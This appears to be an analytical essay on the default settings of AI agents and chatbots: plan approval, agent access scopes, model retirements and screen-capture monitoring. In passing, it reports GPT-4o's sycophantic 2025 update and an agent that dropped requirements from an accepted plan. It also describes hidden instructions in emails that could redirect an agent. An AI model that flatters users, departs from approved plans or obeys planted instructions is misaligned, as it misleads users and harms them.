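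However, people can also approve plans without reviewing them carefully. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), ten practitioners described how they review plans. Six skimmed, set themselves a time limit or moved straight on, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. *Waypoint* also cites another company's deployment in which engineers approved 82% of plans, so Claude Code's figure may not be typical. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used simulated assistants for tasks such as booking flights. Plausible-looking plans easily misled users about how far to trust the agent, and users' involvement while it carried out the plan also mattered.

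An agent may not follow a plan even after the user accepts it. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about an agent that explained the requirements correctly and then left some out. In Claude Code, the first option for accepting a plan normally also starts auto mode. The automatic check then reviews individual actions for danger, but a safe action can still depart from the plan the user accepted.

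Felder and colleagues built a tool that makes plans easier to question. It separates what the agent has verified in the code from what it assumes, and lets the developer reject an assumption or add a test that the finished work must pass. Assumptions stand unless the developer objects, because having to confirm each one would have brought back the constant clicking. Sixteen developers who tried both this tool and ordinary plan modes reported more control with the tool, though reviewing took longer. They gave these ratings before seeing what the agents built, so the ratings can't show whether they actually had more control.

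Checkpoints during a task can help with drift. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checkpoints by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to redo work after an unnoticed mistake. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The test didn't compare them with approval of every step. Checkpoints chosen to save time also need a separate rule for irreversible actions, because redoing work can't undo a sent email or the loss of a database.

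Developers seem to want roughly this mixture. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when their instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode serves the second preference badly because it encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This is a strange choice, since the check's known misses come largely from misreading what the user has authorised.

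A person could save attention by reviewing only the actions that the automatic check blocks. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the check performs as it did in Anthropic's tests. It would block about 9 of the dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. The person would then review around 50 requests instead of thousands. Most would be false alarms, and about one dangerous action would go through unseen, but with the requests spread over several days, the person would have time to read each one, especially if the prompt explained the action's consequence and whether the user could undo it.

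Claude Code users can already approve a plan, stay in auto mode and add rules that force a prompt before particular commands, such as publishing code. They can also forbid an action outright. Telling the agent in conversation not to do something works too, but the instruction can be lost in a long session, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any restriction that must hold.

I think a default built from these parts would keep more control than either the old or the new one. The agent would present a short plan with its limits, the check would handle routine actions, and a person would decide on the few that are irreversible or outside the plan. None of these studies has compared that combination with the two defaults, and Yan's results are a reason for caution, because people who were asked about only a few doubtful actions still approved many of them. The results also suggest that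 the developer should supply the first set of limits. Users facing a blank page of rules will mostly choose "ask", and those who never open the page will have no rules.

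## What personal agents may reach and do before the user is asked

Claude Code works mostly in a folder of code, where its user can usually restore an earlier version. A personal agent works across someone's email, calendar, shopping and other online accounts, so its mistakes can affect other people before the user notices them. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that has its own computer and keeps working between conversations.

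Separate defaults determine whether a dot is available, which accounts and files it can reach, and which actions need the user's approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that dots were "enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise", but each employee still has to create a dot before it can read their mail. Even when an administrator has turned on an app such as Gmail, most apps also require the employee to sign in, according to OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026).

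The opposite mistake is probably more common. Someone who approves every email a dot sends may feel in charge of it, even though it reads the whole mailbox without asking.

### Who turns the agent on

On the personal Plus and Pro plans, an adult user has to create a dot before it can do anything. In eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, dots were available during a preview only if an administrator enabled them. Since the preview ended on 18 November, they have been available unless the administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

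The change came faster for ChatGPT's add-in for Microsoft Word. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced the add-in on 17 September and said that access would be on by default from 1 October. An administrator who checked either feature early and found it off could later find it on without having changed the setting. Other settings have stayed off. For example, OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* says that an administrator has to enable tasks that start automatically when something happens in a connected app.

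Microsoft was more cautious with agents in Windows. In the preview it documented in late 2025, the agent features were off by default, and only an administrator could turn them on. The setting applied to everyone who used the PC, so on a family computer one parent could enable agents for the whole household.

### What the agent can reach

Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, described setting up a dot in its first week. It started with its own virtual computer and no access to anything else, then asked for other tools as tasks required them. Voorhees found these requests natural and not annoying. Access to the files on a Mac needed separate permission. But a new dot starts with whatever ChatGPT's memory already holds about its user.

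To connect an account, the user picks the app, signs in to the service that holds the data, reviews the permissions ChatGPT is requesting and authorises them. The service calls each permission a scope. One scope might allow reading mail and another sending it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes, for a related product, how an agent's reach depends on what the account can open, which scopes the user granted and which connections an administrator has enabled. An employee whose account can open every folder in the company therefore gives an agent much more access than a new recruit would, even if both approve the same permissions.

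The user's choice of account matters. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT has accepted several Gmail accounts in the same conversation since 28 August 2026. This is handy for finding a message that could be in either of two inboxes, but it also means a single request can reach both work and private mail.

A dot can also sign in to websites without such a connection. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot can use a saved password once the user approves the login, and then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says the model never sees the password when the dot uses the password manager 1Password. The website, rather than the user or OpenAI, normally sets the session length, so one approval might last twenty minutes at a bank and several months at a shop.

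### Which actions need approval

Once an app is connected, ChatGPT has up to four levels of permission for it, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*:

- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but not make changes without asking.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make changes that OpenAI considers low-risk.
- "Allow all actions" removes the prompts for everything the app supports.

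The low-risk level appears to be the default, since OpenAI writes that it applies when no other policy overrides it. "Allow all actions" is not on the standard account-wide menu, although some individual apps offer it.

OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing security settings, buying something and sharing health information. ChatGPT might ask before taking such an action, refuse it or, under a broader permission, go ahead, so a user can't tell from these examples exactly which emails will need approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how dots add custom rules and a separate check before they act. A user who wants certainty about email would do well to write a rule.

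Purchases through Wallet, a payment feature that OpenAI is introducing for some American subscribers, have a much clearer default. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) say that the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent never sees the real card number. This is a forced choice on every purchase, and few people buy enough in a day to stop reading the details. However, a dot signed in to a shop that already stores the user's card may not need Wallet to pay there, in which case only the general rules for risky actions would cover the purchase.

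xAI chose differently for its own agent, Grok Bot. In xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a card that the user has saved in the Bot's vault pays at checkout without a separate approval each time. People who want to approve every payment are told not to save the card, so they have to enter it again for each purchase. That is a bundled choice, and Wallet shows that it isn't a technical necessity.

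For most other actions, Grok Bot relies on an automatic reviewer, much as Claude Code now does. The reviewer is on by default and lets most actions run. An email the user requested in chat goes out once the reviewer allows it, while an email from a scheduled routine waits as a draft until the user presses "Send". A forwarded message always waits for approval. These rules seem sensible, since a user who has just asked for an email expects it to go out, but may be asleep when a scheduled routine writes one.

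xAI also had to decide what happens when nobody answers. If background work raised the request, it expires after 30 minutes and the Bot does not act. A request that came from a chat stays open until the user answers it, sends another message or changes the reviewer's settings. Silence means no in both cases. But a user who turns off the automatic reviewer also disables any "Ask first" rules they have written, because the rules work only while the reviewer is on. Someone who was merely tired of interruptions could lose the one rule they cared about.

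| | Dots | Grok Bot | Windows agents, late 2025 preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting started | User creates a dot | User sets up a Bot | Off until an administrator of the PC enables the features |
| The user's own computer | Needs a separate grant | Asks every time by default | Agents have separate accounts and limited access to the user's folders |
| Routine actions | Low-risk actions in apps run without a prompt, unless a setting says otherwise | Most run after an automatic check | Varies by agent |
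| Buying | Wallet needs approval for each purchase | A saved card pays without separate approval | Varies by agent |
| An employer's administrator | Can opt the workspace out and restrict apps | Can require the automatic check and limit use of local computers | Can keep the features off |

Voorhees notes that Meta's Muse agents can join Tailscale, a service that links a user's computers in a private network, whereas a dot can connect to only one Mac at a time.

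### Taking access back

Changing a dot's permission from "Allow low-risk actions" to "Always ask" makes ChatGPT ask more often but leaves the account connected. To stop future access, the user has to disconnect the account in ChatGPT's settings. The service that holds the data may have its own control for unlinking the account.

Disconnecting an account doesn't necessarily remove what the agent has already learned from it. If ChatGPT's memory is on, eligible information from a connected Google account may help personalise later answers, according to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*. Memory, data retention and training have separate controls. Disconnecting Gmail also doesn't sign the agent out of other websites, such as a shop, because it doesn't affect their session cookies.

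All of a user's Grok Bots share one cloud computer, and deleting a Bot leaves its files and browser sessions there. xAI therefore tells users to sign out of websites and revoke connections at the source, which most people would probably expect the delete button to do.

### Finding one receipt

Suppose a man's kettle breaks and he connects his mailbox to an agent so it can find the receipt. The mailbox holds 30,000 messages and gets 40 new ones a day. The agent finds the receipt in less than a minute.

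An agent with read-only access to a user's mailbox can't send or delete anything, but it can read their blood test results, tax correspondence, years of messages from their brother, and the password reset links that websites send them. An agent that also has a browser could open one of these links and set a new password, so what an agent can do with read-only access depends on its other tools.

This matters even if the agent isn't malicious, because anyone can email the user hidden instructions for an agent, and a model might mistake them for the user's own. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its protections against such instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it. xAI tells users that its automatic reviewer doesn't count text from an email or a web page as the user's request. That should help, though a model still has to tell the two apart.

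With full access, the agent could also write to the shop in his name, delete the receipt or create a rule that forwards his mail to another address. A forwarding rule would keep working after he disconnected the agent. Confirmation prompts are most useful for these actions, since they could stop the agent before it sends or deletes anything.

Read-only access that expires after an hour still exposes all 30,000 messages during that hour. What it protects is his future mail. It also means that a hostile email arriving next March can't influence the agent through his mailbox. The number of messages within the agent's reach over a year depends on both the time limit and how far back the agent may look:

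| | Access ends after the task | Access continues for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole mailbox | 30,000 | 44,600 |
| Last 30 days and anything new | 1,200 | 15,800 |

The time limit alone cuts the total by about a third, and limiting the search to recent mail cuts it by almost two thirds. Together they cut it by 97%, and the agent would still find a receipt from last week. The user would struggle to set this up, because Google's standard read-only scope for Gmail covers the whole mailbox. The simplest way to get the same protection is for him to find the receipt and give the agent that one message, but then he is doing the search he wanted the agent to do.

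Companies can build narrower access when they want to. OpenAI's Enterprise customers can make small internal websites that draw on a visitor's connected apps. The visitor approves read-only access, which works only while they are using the site, and background tasks can't reuse it. The feature stays off until an administrator enables it for each plugin. Administrators can also keep ChatGPT from accessing Outlook emails with certain confidentiality labels, but OpenAI offers this control to workspaces, so it doesn't help people using personal accounts.

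### Do people understand what they are granting?

Studies of phone and web apps give good reason to doubt that users notice or understand permission requests. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. At the time, Android showed the full list before installation. Later versions ask when an app needs access, as dots do. People may understand a request better when they can see what prompted it.

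In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked 214 people to review the apps and sign-ins they had authorised on their Google accounts. Participants worried most about access to details such as their email address and less about access to their emails, calendars and stored files, though these reveal far more. The researchers suggest that people may have extended their trust in Google to the apps connected to it, and someone connecting Gmail to ChatGPT could easily do the same.

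Yuhao Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how people decide what an agent may access and trained a model to predict their decisions. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% when it was confident. Without a person's past decisions to learn from, its accuracy was 66.9%. A developer could use such a model to set a personalised default of the kind Sunstein describes and ask the user only when the model is unsure.

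But the model is trained on what people chose, which may differ from what they would choose if they understood the choice. If most people wrongly think that access to their email is less sensitive than access to their address, an accurate model will reproduce the mistake. Yan's results suggest that asking people whether they feel in control wouldn't reveal the problem either.

### Would narrow access make agents useless?

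The complaint is fair for much of what people want from these products. OpenAI's examples include a dot that detects an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and another that finds a television on sale for $300 less than its owner paid a few weeks earlier. The second dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request only once the owner approves. It could spot the price drop only because it already had information about the purchase, and it could not have done so if its access had ended when the television arrived.

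Narrow access can also be tedious. Voorhees has a Mac on the desk and two more that run scripts in the background. To let the dot use one of the background machines, Voorhees has to connect to it and grant permission from there, which may not work over a bad café connection. Permissions that expired daily would make this worse. Even monthly renewal would mean 144 requests a year for someone with 12 connected accounts, and approval fatigue would probably lead them to approve most of them without thinking.

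Still, the complaint doesn't justify giving every task as much access as the most demanding one needs. Monitoring an internet bill requires standing access to messages from one company, while finding a receipt requires only a single search. A developer could end access for a one-off task when the task is done, and end standing access only when the agent stops using it. Android has worked this way since 2020, withdrawing permissions from apps that people haven't opened for months. People who use a connection would never see a renewal request, and those who forgot about it would be protected without doing anything.

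Limiting an agent's access to email from one sender or one month would require services such as Gmail to offer scopes that narrow, which OpenAI can't create alone. OpenAI could, however, enforce similar limits in its own software before the model sees any messages. This would protect users less, because the company would still hold the broader access, but it would keep most of the mailbox away from a model that hidden instructions might mislead.

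The man's brother also has something to lose, but nobody asks for his consent. He may have written about his debts expecting only one person to read the message. The Record quotes Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says a ChatGPT feature for bank accounts can reveal people's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships even without the power to change anything. Access to a mailbox can reveal the same things about everyone who has written to its owner.

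The man could always have shown his brother's email to a friend. An agent differs mainly in scale, because it can search every message from every correspondent to answer one question, and some of what it finds may stay in its memory. More confirmation prompts would do little to protect the brother, since the man answers them and his attention is on the kettle. Limiting what the agent can read protects the brother much better. For example, an agent that can see only last month's messages from shops won't read about the debts.

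## Model updates that replace the version people were using

Developers replace their models every few months, so someone who has carefully set an agent's permissions may later find a different model acting under those permissions. If the user does nothing, what happens depends on how they access the model.

Chatbot users get whichever model the company serves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that GPT-6 began reaching paying users' chats on 7 October 2026 and free users' chats a day later. Some users can pick an older model from a menu for as long as the company keeps it there. Software developers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and write the model's name into their code. The name can be a moving one, which always leads to a recent version, or it can be pinned to one version.

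### Moving names and pinned versions

OpenAI uses the name `chat-latest` for whichever model is the latest in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company switched the name to new versions on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for products that customers depend on. Google has similar names, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, and promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind one.

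A developer using a moving name may not know which model is answering. The forum post *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI* describes a test that sent seven prompts to the moving name and to two known models. The moving name's answers exactly matched the older model's on five prompts and the newer model's on four. The two known models must have given the same answer to at least two prompts, so the test couldn't identify the model behind the name.

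Pinned versions last longer, but they are eventually retired too. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026, it told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. Anthropic also sets a minimum lifetime for newer models, so developers know that Claude Fable 5.2 will stay available until at least 9 November 2027.

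OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models, three months for specialised ones, and as little as two weeks for previews. It gave six months for the original GPT-5 but only three for its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that this was "without required notice". OpenAI allows itself a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but its page doesn't give such a reason for these models.

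| Arrangement | Notice | If the developer does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, pinned version | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI, pinned version | Usually six months, less for specialised and preview models | Requests fail |
| Google, "latest" name | Two weeks | The new model answers |
| Microsoft's Azure cloud service | At least two weeks before a new version becomes the default | Depends on the customer's upgrade policy |

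Google recommends using specific "stable" model names in finished products and says these models usually don't change. But on 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use, Google announced that requests for it now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers who had deliberately chosen a fixed version had their model changed anyway.

A failed request is hard to miss, but it can take a product offline. Rerouting keeps the product running but hides the change. A shop with a parcel-tracking chatbot would probably prefer rerouting, while a hospital that has tested one version for summarising patients' notes might prefer an error to a summary from an untested version.

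Microsoft lets customers choose in advance how each standard deployment of a model handles updates. They can have it upgrade when a new default version appears, have it upgrade when the current version retires, or refuse automatic upgrades, in which case the deployment will eventually stop working. Customers who choose nothing seem to get the first option. A Microsoft forum moderator, answering Shah's (2026) question about an upgrade in *Azure OpenAI GPT40 auto upgrade and retirement*, described automatic updating as the default policy.

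A model's behavior can change even when its name doesn't. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised developers who used images to rerun their tests.

### GPT-4o's update, removal and return

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI updated it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

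By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users couldn't restore the old version themselves, so anyone who disliked the new one had to wait for OpenAI to decide to replace it.

Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company overruled them because its measurements looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but testing whether people like a model is a poor way to catch flattery. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and these can favour agreeable answers.

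OpenAI then promised to announce even subtle updates and to consider testing some of them first with users who opted in. It still makes changes that users can't easily see. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two settings, because users preferred faster answers. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, so people who had asked for longer thinking got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

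The larger dispute began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described many unhappy users and was surprised that OpenAI removed the old models at the same time as it released the new one. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. In a post that Willison quoted, Altman added that OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to offer older models.

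At first, Plus users had to turn on "show legacy models" to find GPT-4o, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. The following week, OpenAI returned it to the main menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. Free users did not get it back.

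OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only fifteen days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It argued that newer models had better personalities and more settings for adjusting them.

### What the 0.1% figure can show

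OpenAI also justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't say how many users were able to choose it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) noted that only paying subscribers had the model menu. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT and, say, 5% of them paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the menu. A daily figure would also usually miss someone who opened GPT-4o once a week to work on a novel. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

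The default also distorts the figure. Until GPT-5 launched in August 2025, most people got GPT-4o without choosing it, so its users included people who didn't care which model answered them. After the launch, those people counted as users of GPT-5 and its successors. GPT-4o's share of users therefore exaggerated how many people preferred it before the launch and probably understates how many do now.

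The low share still suggests that most paying users who didn't select GPT-4o were not very attached to it, since by the end they could do so with little effort. But the share doesn't measure how much those who did select it lost, because someone who finds GPT-4o slightly friendlier counts the same as someone who has spent a year building a working routine around it.

Altman's plan to watch usage therefore favoured whichever model OpenAI made the default. A better test would be to make the old model the default again for a random group of users and count how many switch away. OpenAI could also show people answers from both models without labels, although the April update suggests that people may pick the more flattering answer.

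### More notice for shorter-lived models

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users more warning of the other retirements listed here than it gave for GPT-4o on either occasion.

| Model | Announcement | Left or leaves ChatGPT | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | Three months |
| GPT-4o, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
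| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | Four weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | Late November 2026 | 23 December 2026 | About a month |

MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) reported that the three-month period for GPT-5 applied to paying subscribers. IT之家's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026) reported that OpenAI would remove GPT-5.5 from both ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, on every plan.

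Models don't last as long as they used to. GPT-4o spent about 21 months in ChatGPT, while GPT-5.1 lasted four months and GPT-5.5 less than six. A user who needs a few weeks to adapt to a new model now has to do so several times a year.

OpenAI's latest update, which replaces GPT-5.6 with GPT-6.2, drew familiar complaints. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans of the old model considered GPT-6.2 inferior, and Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) covered protests on X. People who are happy with an update rarely post about it, so we can't tell from the protests how common this view is.

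OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer than everyone else (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Their workspaces move to the newest models automatically, but OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that these customers can turn on older ones for a limited period.

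Retiring a model also affects old conversations, because OpenAI moves existing chats and custom GPTs to the closest current model. Someone who returned in April 2026 to a chat begun with GPT-5.1 would have continued it with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4.

### Updates that turn on new features

An update can change the settings around a model as well as the model itself. Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI tools for writing, making images and summarising notifications, was opt-in when it reached iPhones in October 2024. With iOS 18.3, in January 2025, Apple began turning it on automatically when people set up a supported phone or installed the update. Anyone who didn't want it had to turn it off in the settings. Some users who had done so later reported that another update turned it back on.

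The January update also fixed a security flaw that attackers were already exploiting, and it paused AI summaries of news notifications, which had produced false headlines. People who avoided the update to keep Apple Intelligence off would have missed both changes. They could have installed the update and then turned Apple Intelligence off, if they knew about the switch.

Some features do little harm when they are on by default. In October 2026, OpenAI added predictions to Codex that suggest a user's next message. They are on by default for personal Pro users in the test, but the user has to accept a suggestion and then send it. Claude Code's automatic approvals and Anthropic's new training terms also reached existing users through changed defaults, but more was at stake in those changes.

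Updates can take features away too. When OpenAI improved the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it removed canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, from that model. Paying users could keep canvas by choosing an older model until OpenAI retired that model.

### The case for updating everyone

Software security provides good evidence for automatic updates. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich compared how quickly users of four web browsers moved to new versions. Chrome installed updates without asking, and three weeks after a release up to 97% of its active users had the latest version. The figures were 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Google makes Chrome, and people who chose it may have differed from Opera's users, but the gaps are large.

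A 2015 study led by Antonio Nappa followed 1,593 software vulnerabilities on 8.4 million computers. By the time a working attack was available, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the fix. Programs that updated automatically received fixes significantly faster.

Chatbot companies can make a similar argument. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of mental and emotional distress and respond better. People in distress are unlikely to look through a settings menu for a safer model, so an opt-in update would probably have missed many of them.

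A security fix usually changes a small part of a program, while a new model can change almost every answer. OpenAI believes that several changes in its April 2025 update, each of which had looked useful on its own, together made GPT-4o flatter people. Because the update was delivered automatically, the fault reached users as quickly as a fix would have. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a similar problem on a larger scale, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind, but that setting didn't cover the kind of file that caused the crash.

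Bad updates can also make people avoid good ones. Kami Vaniea, Emilee Rader and Rick Wash interviewed 37 Windows users for a 2014 study and found that some had stopped installing updates after one changed a program in ways they disliked.

A company can often fix a safety problem without removing the old model. In the October update, OpenAI also had ChatGPT send sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a model without extended reasoning, presumably including GPT-4o. Users could write a short story with their usual model and still get the safer one in a crisis. Safety is therefore a stronger reason to send fixes to everyone than to remove every old model.

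### The case for asking first

A new model can be better on average and still disrupt someone's work. The forum post *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT* is by a user who isn't a developer but had built routines around GPT-5.1's behavior. The user asked OpenAI to bring the model back, or at least to sell access to older models or stable versions. A company could have pinned a version from the start, but most chatbot users don't write software.

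Some people become attached to a model. In *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a user described setting up ChatGPT with many stored memories and conversational guidelines after a painful break-up. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* acknowledges that people who value a model's character lose something when it is retired, and offers advice on easing the transition.

Users' attachment to a model isn't always a good reason to keep it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a critic, Terre, arguing that GPT-4o was prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. On this view, the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because people fought its retirement after it had become so good at pleasing them.

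That may be true of some users, but not necessarily of all. A novelist who liked GPT-4o's prose and a person whose delusions it encouraged would both have picked it from the menu. Terre's argument also gives OpenAI a reason to withdraw the model carefully, since a sudden removal may do the most harm to the people who depend on it most.

### Delay, notice, overlap and rollback

A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad update reaches before the company notices. It works well for faults that show up quickly, as in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week after its monitoring tools detected a rise in flagged content. It is less effective against faults that people enjoy at first, and users have no say because the company decides who gets the update first. With GPT-5.1, enterprise and education customers had a better option, a switch that let them try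 the model for seven days before it became their default.

Advance notice helps developers most. With six months' notice, they can test a replacement and change their code, and they usually have someone responsible for reading the notices. A ChatGPT user with four weeks' notice can save some favourite answers and try the new model, but can't keep the old one.

During an overlap, people can give both models the same task and compare the results. Notice alone doesn't allow this, and people can't know whether they will miss a model until they have used its replacement. Overlap costs money, and Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. But OpenAI planned to serve two 2024 versions of GPT-4o to developers for eleven months after removing the model from ChatGPT. This suggests that a longer overlap for paying subscribers was possible, although those versions may have behaved differently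 from the one chat users knew, and serving ChatGPT's users could cost much more.

A right to roll back protects people who missed the notice, because they can act after they discover the change. Microsoft keeps the previous major version of a model available until its retirement date, so a customer whose product breaks can return to it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 as a concession to protests, which are less likely to help someone whose preferred model has only a few hundred users. Even a formal right to roll back ends when the company retires the old version, unless people can download the model and run it themselves.

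For chatbots, the best default is probably to move everyone to the new model and let them switch back from the model menu for about three months, with safety fixes applied to both versions. People who prefer the old model would have time to finish a project or adapt, and everyone else would get the improvement without doing anything. Paying users had roughly this arrangement when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.

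## Monitoring that users can refuse and monitoring they cannot

Some AI products record what people do so that users can find it again later. AI companies also scan conversations to catch users who might hurt someone. Companies usually let users refuse the searchable history but not the safety scanning. Refusing the history mostly reduces the user's own convenience, while refusing the scanning might put someone else at risk.

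### Recall's screenshots

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds while the screen is changing, and software on the computer makes the text and pictures searchable. Someone who remembers seeing a blue sofa can search for it and return to the page it was on. The screenshots stay on the computer. Microsoft estimated that the default storage allowance on a 256 GB machine would hold about three months of them.

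Microsoft's Windows Recall was originally on by default, and users had to go through checkboxes to opt out, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default*. Duo reported that Recall's screenshots could include passwords and financial account numbers. Security researchers described several ways malware could steal the screenshots, and James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero showed that Windows protected the data poorly. An attacker who had access for a minute could have taken a record of months of someone's activity.

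Microsoft reversed the default in June 2024, before any customer had received Recall. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, it promised that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on. It also encrypted the search index and required users to confirm their identity with a PIN, face or fingerprint before viewing their history. Without these safeguards, the opt-in would have protected people who didn't want Recall but left those who used it as exposed as before.

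Microsoft then postponed the launch for more testing and released Recall to the general public in April 2025, still as an opt-in. But a single decision to opt in covers everything that later appears on the screen. Someone who turns Recall on in March to keep track of recipes may have forgotten about it by November, when they open a biopsy result. Microsoft added a filter for passwords and card numbers, but when Tom's Hardware tested a preview in December 2024, Recall saved a card number typed into Notepad. Users can exclude apps and websites and delete old screenshots, so they can undo most of what Recall does unless someone has already copied the screenshots.

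Recall's new default did not protect people whose messages appear on someone else's screen, because Windows lets only the computer's user decide whether to turn Recall on. If a woman sends a message that disappears after a day to a friend who uses Recall, the friend's computer may keep a picture of it for months.

In May 2025, the messaging app Signal turned on a default setting in its Windows app that makes its window appear blank in screenshots, including those taken by Microsoft's Recall. The setting uses a Windows feature designed to stop people from copying films. It protects people who message a Recall user without requiring them to do anything, as long as that user leaves it on. Signal acknowledged that the setting could interfere with screen readers and other accessibility tools, so it let users turn it off. The setting protects only Signal's own window, so Recall could still capture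 a message if the user pasted it into an email.

### Chatbot memory

A chatbot's memory stores details from past conversations to personalise later ones. In ChatGPT, memory is on by default for most users, who can turn it off. In June 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on free users' past chats. It turned the feature on automatically for those who already had memory enabled, except in Europe, where they had to turn it on themselves. Two months later, Google turned on Gemini's version by default and let users opt out.

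Users who refuse chatbot memory lose little beyond personalised answers. Memory is also easier to notice than Recall, because a chatbot that mentions your daughter's nut allergy has obviously kept a record of it. But people may not notice it until the chatbot brings up something private in front of a colleague. Erasing a memory can also take more than one step, since deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

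Users are the main beneficiaries of both Recall and memory, so a company that wants people to use either feature can explain why it's useful. That makes an opt-in reasonable for both. The case is stronger for Recall, which collects whatever is on the screen, than for memory, which works from things people have chosen to tell a chatbot.

### From a flagged chat to the police

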